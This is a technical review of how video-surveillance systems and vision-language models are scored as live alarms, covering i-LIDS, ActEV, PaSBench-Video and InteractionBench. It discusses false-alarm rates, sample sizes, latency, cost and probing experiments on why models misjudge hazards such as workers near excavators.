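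These rates suit the test's purpose better than they would suit a live alarm. The systems searched stored footage for 20 everyday activities, such as sitting down or opening a car door, and could process all of it before answering. A good score would be weak evidence of recall at one false alarm a week. According to a copy of NIST's *ActEV* website, the original site is offline and nobody can submit results any more.

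The UK Home Office built its i-LIDS tests around live alerts. It launched this library of CCTV footage in 2006 to help government buyers choose products, with scenarios such as bags left on an underground platform and people in a "sterile zone" between two security fences. According to *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011), each product had to process a private set of about 24 hours of footage. The Home Office scored it with a weighted version of F1:

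$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,r\,p}{r+\alpha p}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to recall. For the sterile zone, $\alpha$ was 0.65 if the product alerted a guard and 75 if it only triggered a recording for later review. A product with 95% recall and 50% precision would score 0.61 for alerting a guard and 0.94 for triggering recordings. The Home Office kept the pass mark secret.

This score still depends on how often events occur in the footage, and actors performed many of the i-LIDS events. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) lists 113 intrusions in about ten and a half hours of public test video from one sterile-zone camera. A system that caught all of them and raised 12 false alarms would have a precision of 90%. At that rate it would raise about 27 false alarms a day, so at a fence with one real intruder a year, only about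 1 alert in 10,000 would be real. The Home Office stopped distributing the footage in November 2014, but BRE, a building research organisation, continued to offer evaluations commercially, according to the Home Office's page on the *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*.

### Matching alerts to events

Counting errors in continuous video requires a rule for matching alerts to events. NIST (2012) used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing, so one alert can't count as the detection of two events. In ActEV, a pair is valid only if the time shared by the alert and the event is more than 20% of the total time they cover together. For a five-second alert during a one-minute event, that share is 8%, so the event would count as missed and the alert as a false alarm, even if staff learned everything they needed from it.

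Under the i-LIDS rules, a system had ten seconds from the start of an event to raise an alert. Further alerts within those ten seconds didn't count. After that, any alert counted as a false alarm, even if the intruder was still there. The Home Office logged at most one false alarm every five seconds. It also ignored the first five minutes of each recording, so that systems could adapt to the scene.

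Lohani and colleagues proposed a different rule. If an alert comes late but the intrusion is still going on, the event counts as missed, but the alert does not count as false. They applied several rules to the same outputs from two systems, a person detector based on YOLO and their own earlier system, which learns what a scene normally looks like. Neither is a vision-language model.

The person detector often stopped detecting an intruder and then detected him again, raising a new alert each time. On one camera, it raised no alerts outside real intrusions, so its precision was 100% under the new rule, although it was poor under the i-LIDS rule. On the other camera, the person detector had better precision and recall when the researchers counted frames, but their own system detected more intrusions within one or two seconds. The researchers had an interest in a rule that favored their own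 system, but the new rule also raised the person detector's precision.

Merging rules can change a false-alarm count just as much. Suppose a coat lies on the track for ten minutes and the model flags it in all 200 three-second windows. Counting each window gives 200 false alarms. If the software sends an alert for each window, the five-second rule reduces them to about 100. If it sends an alert only when the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes", there is one. A published hourly rate is therefore hard to interpret without the merging rule.

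Continuous video has no natural unit for counting correct silences, when a system rightly raises no alarm. Lohani and colleagues point out that five quiet minutes and five quiet days can't both count as one correct silence, and NIST marks this outcome as "not computable" in ActEV. So neither uses specificity, which requires a count of harmless cases.

Counting missed events requires someone to know that they happened. Annotators can watch a whole recording, but nobody does this for every live camera, a problem that the French committee evaluating cameras at the Paris Olympics also faced. Annotators also disagree about whether an event happened. When Liu and colleagues had people label UCF-Crime again, at least 30% of the videos originally labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary were relabelled as normal. Under the original labels, a model that raised no alert on those videos would be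 scored as missing events that some people can't see either. The annotators agreed much more closely on when an event started than on when it ended, with a typical spread of 0.5 seconds for starts and 5.8 seconds for ends, which is a good reason to score alerts by the start of an event.

### Scores that include delay

AUC weights a frame at the end of an event the same as one at the start. Lohani and colleagues account for delay by reporting recall within time limits of one, two and ten seconds. PaSBench-Video, a test of vision-language models, has its own timing measures.

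Liu and colleagues instead reduce the credit gradually. In their latency-aware average precision, a detection that comes after a fraction $\Delta$ of the event has passed earns

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{7(2\Delta-1)}}$$

The credit for an alert is nearly 1 at the start of the event, 0.5 halfway through and nearly 0 at the end. The score uses these credits in place of ordinary recall. Delay is measured relative to the length of the event, so an alert one minute after a fall gets 0.97 if the person lies on the track for four minutes, while an alert after ten seconds gets only 0.5 if the person climbs out after twenty. Whether a train can be stopped in time, however, depends on how many seconds are left.

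Another recent score, JeAUG, doesn't measure delay at all, although its creators present it as a measure of "both speed and accuracy". Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VAGU & GtS*, designed it for models that both describe an anomaly and say when it happened. A language model rates the description from 1 to 10, and the score is

$$\text{JeAUG} = \min(\gamma F, 1) \times \text{description rating}$$

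where $\gamma$ adjusts for the length of the video. $F$ depends on how well the predicted time span overlaps the real one, and rises from 0.5 for no overlap to about 0.99 for an overlap of 70% or more. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, a model that describes a fall perfectly but puts it at entirely the wrong time still gets half marks.

The JeAUG formula has no term for processing speed or false alarms. Gao and colleagues list speed separately. The two methods with the highest JeAUG scores, 4.58 and 4.47, process only 0.19 and 0.24 frames a second, which is too slow even for a camera sampled once a second. The best version of Gao and colleagues' own method scored 4.30 at 36 frames a second, so it would be a much better choice for live video. JeAUG is useful for comparing how well models explain recorded incidents, but an operator choosing an alarm would need figures for speed and false alarms.

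### How much footage a claim needs

If a system raises no false alarms in 300 camera-days of testing, the $3/T$ rule establishes, with 95% confidence, only that its false-alarm rate is below one per 100 camera-days. The same claim requires about 474 camera-days if there is one false alarm and about 630 if there are two.

Public tests are far shorter than this. The main test in NIST's *TRECVID 2015 Evaluation for Surveillance Event Detection* used nine hours of airport video, and the ActEV test set has 16 hours. If a system raised no false alarms, the first test would show only that its rate was below 8 a day, and the second that it was below 4.5 a day.

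Recall needs a separate calculation because it depends on the number of real events, not on the hours of footage. If the true recall were 90%, the chance of detecting all 29 of 29 events would be $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. Detecting all 29 therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that recall is above about 90%. Establishing a higher recall with the same confidence would take many more events.

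| Claim, at 95% confidence | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 473 |

After the change to its prompt, Gemini detected all nine staged falls in the home. By this calculation, that result supports only a claim that recall is above about 72%. With one real fall a year, the rail operator would have to wait 29 years to support a claim of 90% recall.

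These figures hold only if the events are independent and the test resembles normal use. Neighbouring frames are so alike that, as Abdulaziz and Bondarev note, the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos than the number of frames. Long recordings can have the same problem. An operator can collect 300 camera-days by running 300 cameras for one day, but if that is a dry day in June, the test won't cover snow, headlights on wet rails or low winter sun. Running one camera for 300 days covers most of the weather but only one platform.

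### Staged events

Since real events are rare, testers often hire actors. More than 100 actors performed the scenes for the ActEV footage at a training centre in Indiana. In the i-LIDS sterile zone footage, people walked, ran, crawled and rolled towards the fence, some carrying ladders. The footage also included rabbits, foxes, bats and insects on the lens, all of which can cause false alarms.

Staged events can reveal weaknesses that a few real events might not. The person detector that Lohani and colleagues tested was trained on pictures of standing people, and it did not detect crawling or rolling intruders until they stood up. If the first few real intruders had walked, the operator would not have discovered this.

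Twenty-nine falls by one actor on one afternoon are much weaker evidence than 29 by different people at different stations. Actors also know where the camera is and may fall more carefully, or more visibly, than someone who faints. Some events are too dangerous to stage, and Liu and colleagues point out that datasets recorded with actors lack severe events such as explosions.

Staged events are therefore best for estimating recall, but testers should count false alarms over long stretches of ordinary footage. The fall test in the home measured the two separately in this way. Precision calculated from a mix of staged events and ordinary footage means little, because testers could raise it by staging more events.

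Harmless scenes that look dangerous are also scarce, but testers can stage or generate them too. Liu and colleagues used video-generating models to turn frames from crime scenes into clips of ordinary behaviour in the same places, such as people shopping peacefully in a cramped store. Ten existing anomaly detectors had high false-positive rates on such clips. Some of those errors may come from oddities in the generated video, so a railway would still need to film real passengers crouching to tie their shoes near the platform edge.

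## Benchmark tests of vision-language models

Tests on recorded video differ on whether vision-language models more often miss dangerous events or raise false alarms. In March 2026, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* reported that a small Google model missed most abnormal behaviour in surveillance clips but seldom raised a false alarm. In June, *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on videos of the moments before accidents and on safe videos, and several models also gave warnings for most of the safe videos. An operator would have to make the Google model more likely to raise an alarm and these models less likely to.

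### Abnormal clips that a model called normal

The March study gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite clips of one, two or three seconds from two public surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. The model answered 1 (anomaly) or 0 for each clip, and a clip counted as anomalous if any of its frames did. The researchers compared 13 basic prompts, one they wrote and twelve that newer language models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, wrote in short, medium and long versions. Most of these prompts asked about behaviour that was unusual, unsafe or unexpected. A second version of each prompt added the dataset's list of anomalies, such as fighting and theft.

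With the generic prompts, precision on ShanghaiTech was between 82% and 100%, but recall was below 10% in 37 of the 39 combinations of prompt and clip length. The combination with the lowest recall, 0.69%, had a precision of 100%, which must have been calculated from very few alerts. Results on CHAD were similar, with recall between 1.5% and 16%.

The best result on ShanghaiTech came from a prompt that listed the anomalies to look for. It reached an F1 of 0.64 on three-second clips, with 53% recall and 81% precision, while the same prompt without the list scored 0.09. The paper's abstract presents this as a rise in the peak score, which overstates the gain because the best generic prompt had already reached 0.29. On CHAD, the best F1 was 0.48, with 34% recall and 90% precision.

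The rest of the prompt's wording affected scores almost as much as the list of anomalies. On three-second ShanghaiTech clips, prompts that named the same anomalies scored from 0.16 to 0.64. The lowest-scoring prompt was long, and more detailed instructions often did no better than moderately detailed ones.

Part of the low recall probably comes from the labels. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that anomalies in ShanghaiTech and similar datasets include cycling and jumping. Several of the generic prompts described routine daily activities as normal, so a model that followed them could reasonably answer 0 for a cyclist. The March study concludes that the model needed "categorical confidence" more than better vision. A simpler explanation is that the list specified what the dataset's creators meant by an anomaly. A railway can be equally specific by asking the model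 about a person on the track.

The high precision is also less reassuring because it depends on how common anomalies are in the test. If a third of the three-second clips contained one, 81% precision and 53% recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. At that rate, a platform camera would produce about 1,800 false positives a day.

### Warnings before an accident

*PaSBench-Video* contains 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 safe ones. In each risk video, annotators marked the first frame that justifies a warning and the first frame of the accident. The time between the two is the risk window. In one home video, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib and falls about eight seconds later. In a dashcam video, a vehicle ahead starts to brake 1.5 seconds before a collision with a cyclist. The median risk window is 3.0 seconds overall, 2.2 seconds in driving and 5.3 seconds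 in daily life.

The models received only past and current frames. Every 0.3 seconds, a model received the latest three seconds of video and its own written summary of the scene so far, then either issued a warning or stayed silent. The instructions in the prompt were to warn only if the frames showed a concrete risk that someone could act on, and to stay silent if the scene was merely abnormal or ambiguous.

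Let $t_r$ be the start of the risk, $t_a$ the time of the accident and $w_1$ the time of the model's first warning. The main results require a warning at least one second before the accident. The benchmark scores each risk video on four measures, each stricter than the one before:

| Measure | What the model must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
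| Any-Det | Warn at any time up to $t_a - 1$ | 94% | 80% | 35% | 17% |
| Any-Hit | Warn at least once from $t_r$ to $t_a - 1$ | 81% | 75% | 33% | 16% |
| First-Hit | Have $w_1$ fall from $t_r$ to $t_a - 1$ | 31% | 28% | 19% | 11% |
| First-Act | Meet First-Hit and name the right risk | 20% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Safe videos flagged | (any warning counts) | 83% | 47% | 27% | 12% |

These scores are from June 2026, and some are combined here from the results for each type of scene. No model scored higher on First-Act than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 20.0%. It warned before almost every accident, but its first warning usually came before there was anything to warn about.

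First-Hit is demanding because the model must stay silent until the risk appears and then warn within a short window, which in a typical driving video lasts 1.2 seconds, or about four decisions. Suppose the risk appears after ten seconds, or 33 decisions, and the model has an independent 5% chance of a false warning at each one. Even if it never missed a real danger, it would avoid a false warning before the risk appears in only 18% of videos. First-Hit therefore measures false alarms as much as detection. It may also be slightly too strict, because annotators marked the later frame when the first sign of danger was ambiguous, so a reasonable warning before that frame counts as premature.

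First-Act also checks the model's explanation. In 37% of the cases that failed only this check, the model pointed to the wrong object of the right kind, such as one vehicle instead of another. In another 34%, it named the wrong kind of thing, such as a pedestrian when the danger was a car running a red light. These errors may be fairly harmless on a railway, where staff who look at the picture can see the danger for themselves, but a driver with two seconds to react might look the wrong way.

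### Homes and roads

The results depend heavily on the type of scene. On videos from home and surveillance cameras, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning before 56.2% of the accidents and flagged 22.7% of the safe videos. On dashcam videos from the Nexar dataset, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%.

The home figure excludes 71 videos of everyday mishaps that also belong to the benchmark's daily-life category and have no safe counterparts. Including them lowers the share of well-timed first warnings to 41.3%.

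Even the flattering figure would produce very few real alerts in ordinary use. If one clip in 10,000 shows a developing accident, the odds that a flagged clip is one of them are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.562}{0.227} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}040}$$

so about 1 alert in 4,000 would be real.

The safe clips also give a rough hourly rate of false alarms. Opus flagged 35 of the 154 safe home and surveillance videos, which last about two hours in total. Counting at most one false alarm per video, that is 17 an hour, or about 400 a day. The true rate on a quiet camera would probably be lower, because people rarely upload uneventful footage, such as video of an empty hallway.

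In driving videos, the warnings barely distinguished accidents from safe driving. Opus warned at some point before 84.6% of the accidents and in 81.9% of the safe videos. Zhao, Xie and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash, whereas open flames or a visible fall stand out in a home. They conclude that the models respond to activity in the scene without working out whether it will lead to harm. That is plausible, but the scores are also consistent with other explanations, such as the models reacting to objects that often appear alongside danger.

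A station platform has both kinds of scene. A person lying on the rails is visually unusual, like the events in the home videos. A passenger about to fall from a crowded platform looks like the other passengers until just before the fall, so warning of it in advance is closer to the driving task.

### Whether better detection must cost more false alarms

Zhao, Xie and colleagues also argue that models can detect more accidents only by flagging more safe videos. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.64, across the 13 models, between the First-Act score and the share of safe videos flagged. This leaves about 59% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 models, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.88.

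Some models depart from the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 had the same First-Act score, 14%, but Flash flagged 27% of the safe videos and Opus flagged 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 71% and scored slightly lower than both. An operator who replaced Sonnet with Flash would get far fewer false alarms without a lower First-Act score.

Comparing models doesn't show what would happen if an operator made one of them stricter. The 13 models differ in ability as well as in how readily they warn, and the correlation reflects both differences. Measuring one model's trade-off requires testing that same model at different thresholds.

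Song and Lee did this in August 2026 with four open models, using the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The table gives the average share of anomalous frames detected on UCF-Crime and on XD-Violence, a second video benchmark.

| False-positive rate allowed, per frame | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 11% |
| 5% | 44% | 40% |
| 10% | 58% | 67% |

Each model trades missed events against false alarms, as every detector with a threshold does. The models did distinguish anomalous frames from normal ones. At a 5% false-positive rate they caught around 40% of the anomalous frames, while flagging frames at random would have caught 5%. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Song and Lee used the correct answers to pick each threshold. They also concern events under way, which are easier to recognise than accidents about to happen. Even the strictest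 setting in the table, at 288 false positives per camera per day, would produce too many false alarms for a railway.

The mix of videos in the June benchmark also makes its overall scores harder to interpret. A video generator made 79 of the 481 risk videos, including all the healthcare and industrial scenes, and none of the safe videos show healthcare or industrial scenes. The benchmark can therefore measure recall in those settings, but not false alarms.

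The generated videos seem to have been easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro met First-Act on 39% of them but only 16% of the real ones, so its overall 20.0% seems to slightly overstate its performance on real video. One likely reason is that the instructions to the generator specified a visible build-up before each accident, which real accidents often lack. Synthetic video can also be harder. In *RoMod* (October 2026), untrained vision-language models scored an AUC of up to 75% on UCF-Crime but only 57–59% on UBnormal, a synthetic dataset that doesn't look photorealistic.

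The selection of test videos may also have favored Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before the human review, Gemini and a large Qwen model screened the candidate risk videos, and the researchers kept only those in which both models judged the accident foreseeable and avoidable. This probably removed some accidents that Gemini would have missed.

### Why the two studies differ

The number of decisions per video explains some of the contrast. In the March study, the model made one decision per clip. In the June study, an average safe video lasted 42 seconds and required about 139 decisions, and a single warning was enough to flag the whole video. If errors were independent, a model with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per decision would flag half of the safe videos. The actual rates were much higher. Opus averaged about 24 warnings per safe video, or 17% of its decisions, and even Gemma-4-31B, one of the models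 that warned least often, did so in about 3% of its decisions.

Results also varied by model, and some models in the June study warned too rarely. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged only 12% of the safe videos, but it warned before only 17% of the accidents. The March study found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, another lightweight model. However, a model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it warns, since GPT-5.4 mini flagged 55% of the safe videos.

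Changing the prompt can take the same model from giving too few alerts to giving too many. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) showed this with sports videos in *From Sports to Safety*. They cut accident videos at the first visible sign of trouble and safe videos at the moment of most vigorous movement. In one prompt, they asked the model directly whether any danger was occurring or about to occur. In a neutral prompt, they asked it to describe the situation and what to pay attention to, and another model then judged whether the description mentioned a hazard.

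| Model | Prompt | Accident videos flagged | Safe videos flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Neutral | 64% | 28% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 67% | 59% | 1.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Neutral | 59% | 13% | 4.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | Direct | 88% | 88% | 1.0 |

The last column is the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of danger. With the direct question, Doubao-Seed-1.8 had high recall on accidents, but it flagged safe videos just as often, so its alerts were worthless. The direct question produced a similar number of warnings when Qiu and colleagues showed the models only the first frame of a safe video, which contains no movement. Their result supports part of the argument in the June study, since it shows a single model gaining recall by raising more false alarms. It also shows that the wording of the question can change how informative an alert is, as well as how often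 the model gives one.

A good instruction for a station camera would name one event and define it, unlike either of these prompts. Such an instruction can probably keep false alarms low, as it did in the home fall-detection test.

*SmartHome-Bench*, an older test from June 2025, shows both errors with the same question. Its 1,203 home-camera clips cover events such as falls, intruders, unattended children and wildlife. The best-known models it tested date from 2024. When asked only to label each clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a recall of 26% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 81%. VILA-13b, an open model, labelled every clip normal.

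The paper reports precision instead of false-positive rates, but those rates can be estimated using the share of abnormal clips. VILA always answered "normal" and was right 46% of the time, so 54% of the clips count as abnormal. The estimated false-positive rate is about 6% for Gemini and about 42% for Claude.

The gap almost disappeared when the prompt also defined an anomaly and told the models to describe the video and reason about it before answering. Gemini's recall rose to 64%, with a false-positive rate of about 15%, while Claude's recall fell to 60%, with a false-positive rate of about 14%. Because the same change made Gemini much more sensitive and Claude much stricter, an operator can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will have the same effect on another.

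Some of the remaining errors were matters of opinion, because annotators could not agree on 91 of the clips but the scoring counts them as abnormal. With the simple prompt, Claude flagged 67% of these clips and Gemini flagged 16%.

The March and June studies are therefore compatible. A small model given a vague question about anomalies produced too few alerts on short clips, while several larger models with a standing instruction to warn of danger produced too many over long runs of decisions. Because the models, prompts and datasets all differed, the two studies can't show how much each contributed. Running the same models on both datasets with both prompts would help separate these effects and would take fairly little compute.

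### Streaming tests with newer models

Several recent benchmarks test models on a video stream, where the model has to choose when to speak. Most are poor tests of an alarm because every stream contains something worth reporting. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven such benchmarks. Only *PaSBench-Video* and *InteractionBench* itself include streams in which the model should stay silent throughout. Without such streams, a benchmark barely penalizes a model that reports an event in every video.

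*InteractionBench*, from October 2026, also covers some models newer than those in the June study. It has 1,060 tasks on 812 videos, including 69 streams with no event. The timing score gives full credit for an answer within a second of the evidence and none after a delay of about five seconds. The silence score falls with each premature or repeated message, and any message in a stream with no event reduces that stream's score to zero. The table gives scores out of 100 for the tasks that require an alert when a particular event happens.

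| System | Timing | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B in a live system | 97.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the same live system | 34.9 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with software tools, given the whole video | 50.0 | 81.5 |
| Human volunteers watching live | 53.3 | 77.2 |

The live system in the first two rows is JoyAI-VL, which has its own memory and its own software for deciding when to speak. With the small Qwen model, it spoke far too much. Replacing Qwen with Claude Opus 5, while leaving that software unchanged, made the system much quieter but often late or silent. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the volunteers, but it could look ahead in the video, which no live alarm can do.

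The silence score overstates the problem a control room would face, because it penalizes repeated messages about one event, which ordinary software can merge. Merging doesn't help with false alarms when nothing has happened, and JoyAI-VL in its standard form produced messages in 89.9% of the streams with no event. Song, Yu and colleagues also deleted messages at random to test whether sending fewer was enough, but the gain in silence came with a loss of timing credit.

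The benchmark has 53 sets of near misses, moments that resemble the target event but don't complete it. To pass a set, a system must respond to the real event but not to the near misses in the same video. Every system built on an open model passed fewer than a third of the sets. Much of what a platform camera records is near misses, such as a person leaning over the edge to look for a train and then stepping back.

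Models also perform poorly when the user names the event precisely. In *DriveStreamBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the user gives an instruction such as "Alert me when the lead vehicle starts moving". The main test has 1,949 driving clips, some of which never show the event. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of events that get a well-timed first alert and the share of event-free clips in which the model stays silent throughout, so a model can't score well by always or never alerting. Every model scored far below the human reference. Models that answered questions about single frames well often did poorly at alerting, which suggests that accuracy on still images is weak evidence of how well a model will work as a live alarm.

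Two other benchmarks are useful mainly for how they score. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (April 2026) introduced a timeliness score and found a clear gap between open and closed models on tasks that require a system to intervene. *TRACE* (September 2026) reports false alarms, misses and delay separately. Two of the systems it tested, MOSS-VL and AURA, were almost equally accurate at moments when they should respond but differed substantially in false alarms and delay. A single combined score would have hidden that difference, which an operator would soon notice.

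### Speed and cost

The June study paused the video while each model worked, so it measured accuracy without a time limit. On 20 May 2026, Zhao, Xie and colleagues measured how long each decision took. The fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds, more than ten times the 0.3-second interval between decisions. Two small Qwen models run on the researchers' own hardware took over 100 seconds. The slowest 5% of responses typically took two to five times as long as the median.

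Running several requests at once would not fix this under the study's design, because each decision uses the summary from the previous one. When a model's first warning fell inside the risk window, the median time left before the accident was 1.7 seconds, so a further delay of 3.5 seconds would put more than half of those warnings after the accident.

Small models can be much faster when they give short answers. In the October tests by Song, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, running on a recent Nvidia chip, the B200, finished at least 94.8% of its decisions within one second. Commercial models accessed over the internet finished at most 6.0% in that time, and systems that let a model use software tools took about 30 seconds per decision. For now, the models fast enough for a live camera are mostly small open ones, including the one with a silence score of 3.7.

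The June study also estimates the cost of watching one camera for a day. The cheapest open models would cost 49 to 109 dollars, several leading commercial models more than 2,000 dollars, and Claude Opus 4.7 up to 12,000 dollars. These estimates assume 28,800 decisions a day, or one every three seconds, but the study tested the models at one every 0.3 seconds. At the same price per decision, the tested rate would cost about ten times as much, from about 490 dollars a day for the cheapest model to as much as 120,000 dollars for Opus.

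The accuracy figures don't apply to a model that decides only every three seconds, though this is a sensible way to save money. Making fewer decisions would probably reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more accidents, because the median risk window is only three seconds and the benchmark requires a warning at least one second before the accident. In a typical driving video, where 1.2 seconds remain for a valid warning, the model would have a chance to give one only about 40% of the time.

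For the rail operator's 100 cameras, even the lowest estimate is about 1.8 million dollars a year. Sending the model only selected clips would reduce this sharply. The gate in the home fall test let through about five clips an hour, or 120 a day. At about 42 cents per decision, the price implied by the June estimate, Opus would then cost around 50 dollars per camera per day. The saving would be smaller on a busy platform, which would trigger such a gate far more often than a private home.

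## Controlled experiments on the causes of errors

A benchmark counts wrong answers but doesn't show what caused them. Suppose a vision-language model monitoring a construction site reports that an excavator may hit a worker who is standing well clear of it. The model may have failed to recognise the worker or the machine. It may have recognised both but not worked out how far apart they were. Or it may have registered the distance and still answered "hazard" because it associates workers and excavators with accidents. A better camera might help if the model couldn't make out the worker, but not if it detected the worker clearly and still misjudged the danger.

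A correct answer can also have more than one explanation. *EviSafe* (2026) notes that in tests of model safety, a model can give a safe response while missing the source of the risk. It can also describe the evidence correctly when asked and still fail to act on it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing one detail of a scene at a time.

### The same worker, near and far

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Zhou took photographs of real construction sites, erased every worker with editing software, and pasted one worker back in, once near the excavator and once far from it. The worker's size and appearance and the rest of the picture stayed the same. After manual screening, 355 pairs remained. Zhou asked the models whether "the visible worker" was inside the excavator's operating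 zone or close enough to be struck, and required them to answer HAZARD or SAFE.

Zhou describes the model's score for a picture as

$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the log-odds of HAZARD over SAFE, so the model answers HAZARD when $S$ is above zero. $r$ is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset $b$ is the average score with the worker far away, $\Delta$ is the average rise when the same worker moves close, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation between pictures. In a model that judges by distance, $b$ should be well below zero and $\Delta$ large enough to raise the scores of near scenes above zero. The index $b/\Delta$ is the offset as a multiple of the effect of distance.

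| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Called hazardous, worker near | 85% | 100% |
| Called hazardous, worker far | 74% | 100% |
| Called hazardous, worker removed | 11% | 100% |
| Offset $b$ | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Effect of distance $\Delta$ | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Index $b/\Delta$ | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| AUC of the model's own score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUC of a probe inside the model | 0.82 | 0.91 |

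For Qwen, an offset of 0.68 means that the odds of answering HAZARD in a typical far scene were about 2 to 1, and moving the worker close nearly doubled them. For InternVL, the odds in a typical far scene were about 3,000 to 1. Moving the worker even further away made little difference. Qwen still answered HAZARD 66% of the time in the most distant quarter of far scenes.

The last row of the table shows that the models encoded the distance. Zhou trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell near scenes from far ones. On pairs it had not seen, the probe separated near from far much better than the models' own answers did. A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, but these models did use it a little, since the near picture got the higher score in 79% of Qwen's pairs and 73% of InternVL's.

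The worker's presence affected both models' scores more than the worker's distance from the excavator. Adding a distant worker to a scene without one raised Qwen's score by 1.48, while moving that worker into the danger zone added only 0.62. For InternVL, the two effects were 3.26 and 1.03. Zhou concludes that both models react more to a worker and an excavator appearing together than to the distance between them. This explanation fits Qwen better. InternVL called every scene hazardous even after Zhou had removed the worker, so an excavator and a prompt about danger were enough for it to report a hazard.

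The index $b/\Delta$ also makes a constant offset look harder to correct than it is. An operator who can read the model's probabilities can cancel any such offset, even InternVL's, by raising the threshold. Changing the threshold does not fix a $\Delta$ that is small compared with $\varepsilon$. With the best possible threshold, the average of Qwen's recall and specificity was 65%, compared with 75% for the probe. This gap is better evidence than $b/\Delta$ that the model does not use all the information it has.

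### How far Zhou's explanation holds

However, when Zhou asked Qwen directly whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for only 62% of the pictures, all of which contained one. Zhou argues that poor vision still can't explain the many false alarms, because missing a worker removes the reason for one. This argument is convincing for Qwen, which seldom raised an alarm in scenes without a worker, but it would be weak for InternVL, which always raised one in such scenes.

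Qwen raised the same kind of false alarm on unedited photographs. Zhou used 70 pictures in which a worker was inside an excavator's operating radius and 70 in which workers and excavators were safely apart. Qwen flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes and 89% of the safe ones. However, the probe trained on edited pictures did hardly better than guessing on these photographs (AUC 0.52). Zhou attributes this to the greater variety of real scenes, which have several workers, odd viewpoints and partly hidden people. Qwen may represent distance in these photographs in a form that the probe can't read, or it may not represent it properly. The evidence that Qwen represents distance but doesn't use it therefore comes from the edited pictures.

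Zhou also tried to remove the bias from inside the models, mostly without success. Attention heads move information between tokens, and switching off the eight heads in Qwen most closely associated with distance shrank the gap between near and far scores by about 11% but did not lower the far scores. Intervening on another group of heads reduced false alarms, but recall also fell, and a stricter threshold would have done just as well. Pushing Qwen's internal state away from the pattern typical of false alarms raised specificity by 0.3 percentage points. Interventions on single neurons also failed.

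One method did beat a stricter threshold. Zhou corrected Qwen's internal state only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. At a recall of 0.78, this gave a specificity of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for a stricter threshold. In InternVL, the correction changed no answers at any strength that Zhou tried.

This is useful as a diagnosis, but the corrected model would still make a poor alarm. An alert from it multiplies the odds of a real hazard by 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the stricter threshold. The rail operator needs a factor in the hundreds of millions. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a probe trained on labelled pairs. The study covers only still images, two small open models and one type of hazard. In video, a model could also use the direction of the excavator's swing, which might strengthen the effect of position or be another cue that the model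 fails to use.

Something similar might explain the many false alarms on safe driving videos in *PaSBench-Video*. To find out, researchers would have to move or remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the video unchanged.

### Hazards that models see but don't report

Models can also miss dangerous events when they detect a hazard but don't account for it in their decision. For *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region. In one pair a traffic light turns red, and in another a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer. The researchers asked three open models whether a request such as "Can I cross now?" was safe in each scene, and separately asked about the changed detail, with questions such as "Is the traffic light red?"

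The models called an unsafe image safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they answered the plain question correctly. So most of these errors were again errors of judgement, but they led to too few warnings, whereas Zhou's models gave too many.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared the models' internal states for the two images to find where information about the hazard was lost. When a model judged correctly, this information passed from the image tokens to the words after them, and then to the answer. In the missed cases, the image tokens still contained the information, but it shifted the state of the following words by only 9–20% of the normal amount, compared with 75–85% under the plain question. Making those words attend more strongly to the relevant image tokens recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, which is good evidence that the weak transfer from image tokens to words was part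 of the cause.

For a station camera, this suggests asking the model whether a person is on the rails and letting fixed rules decide whether there is danger. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used still images and requests for advice, and did not involve an alarm system.

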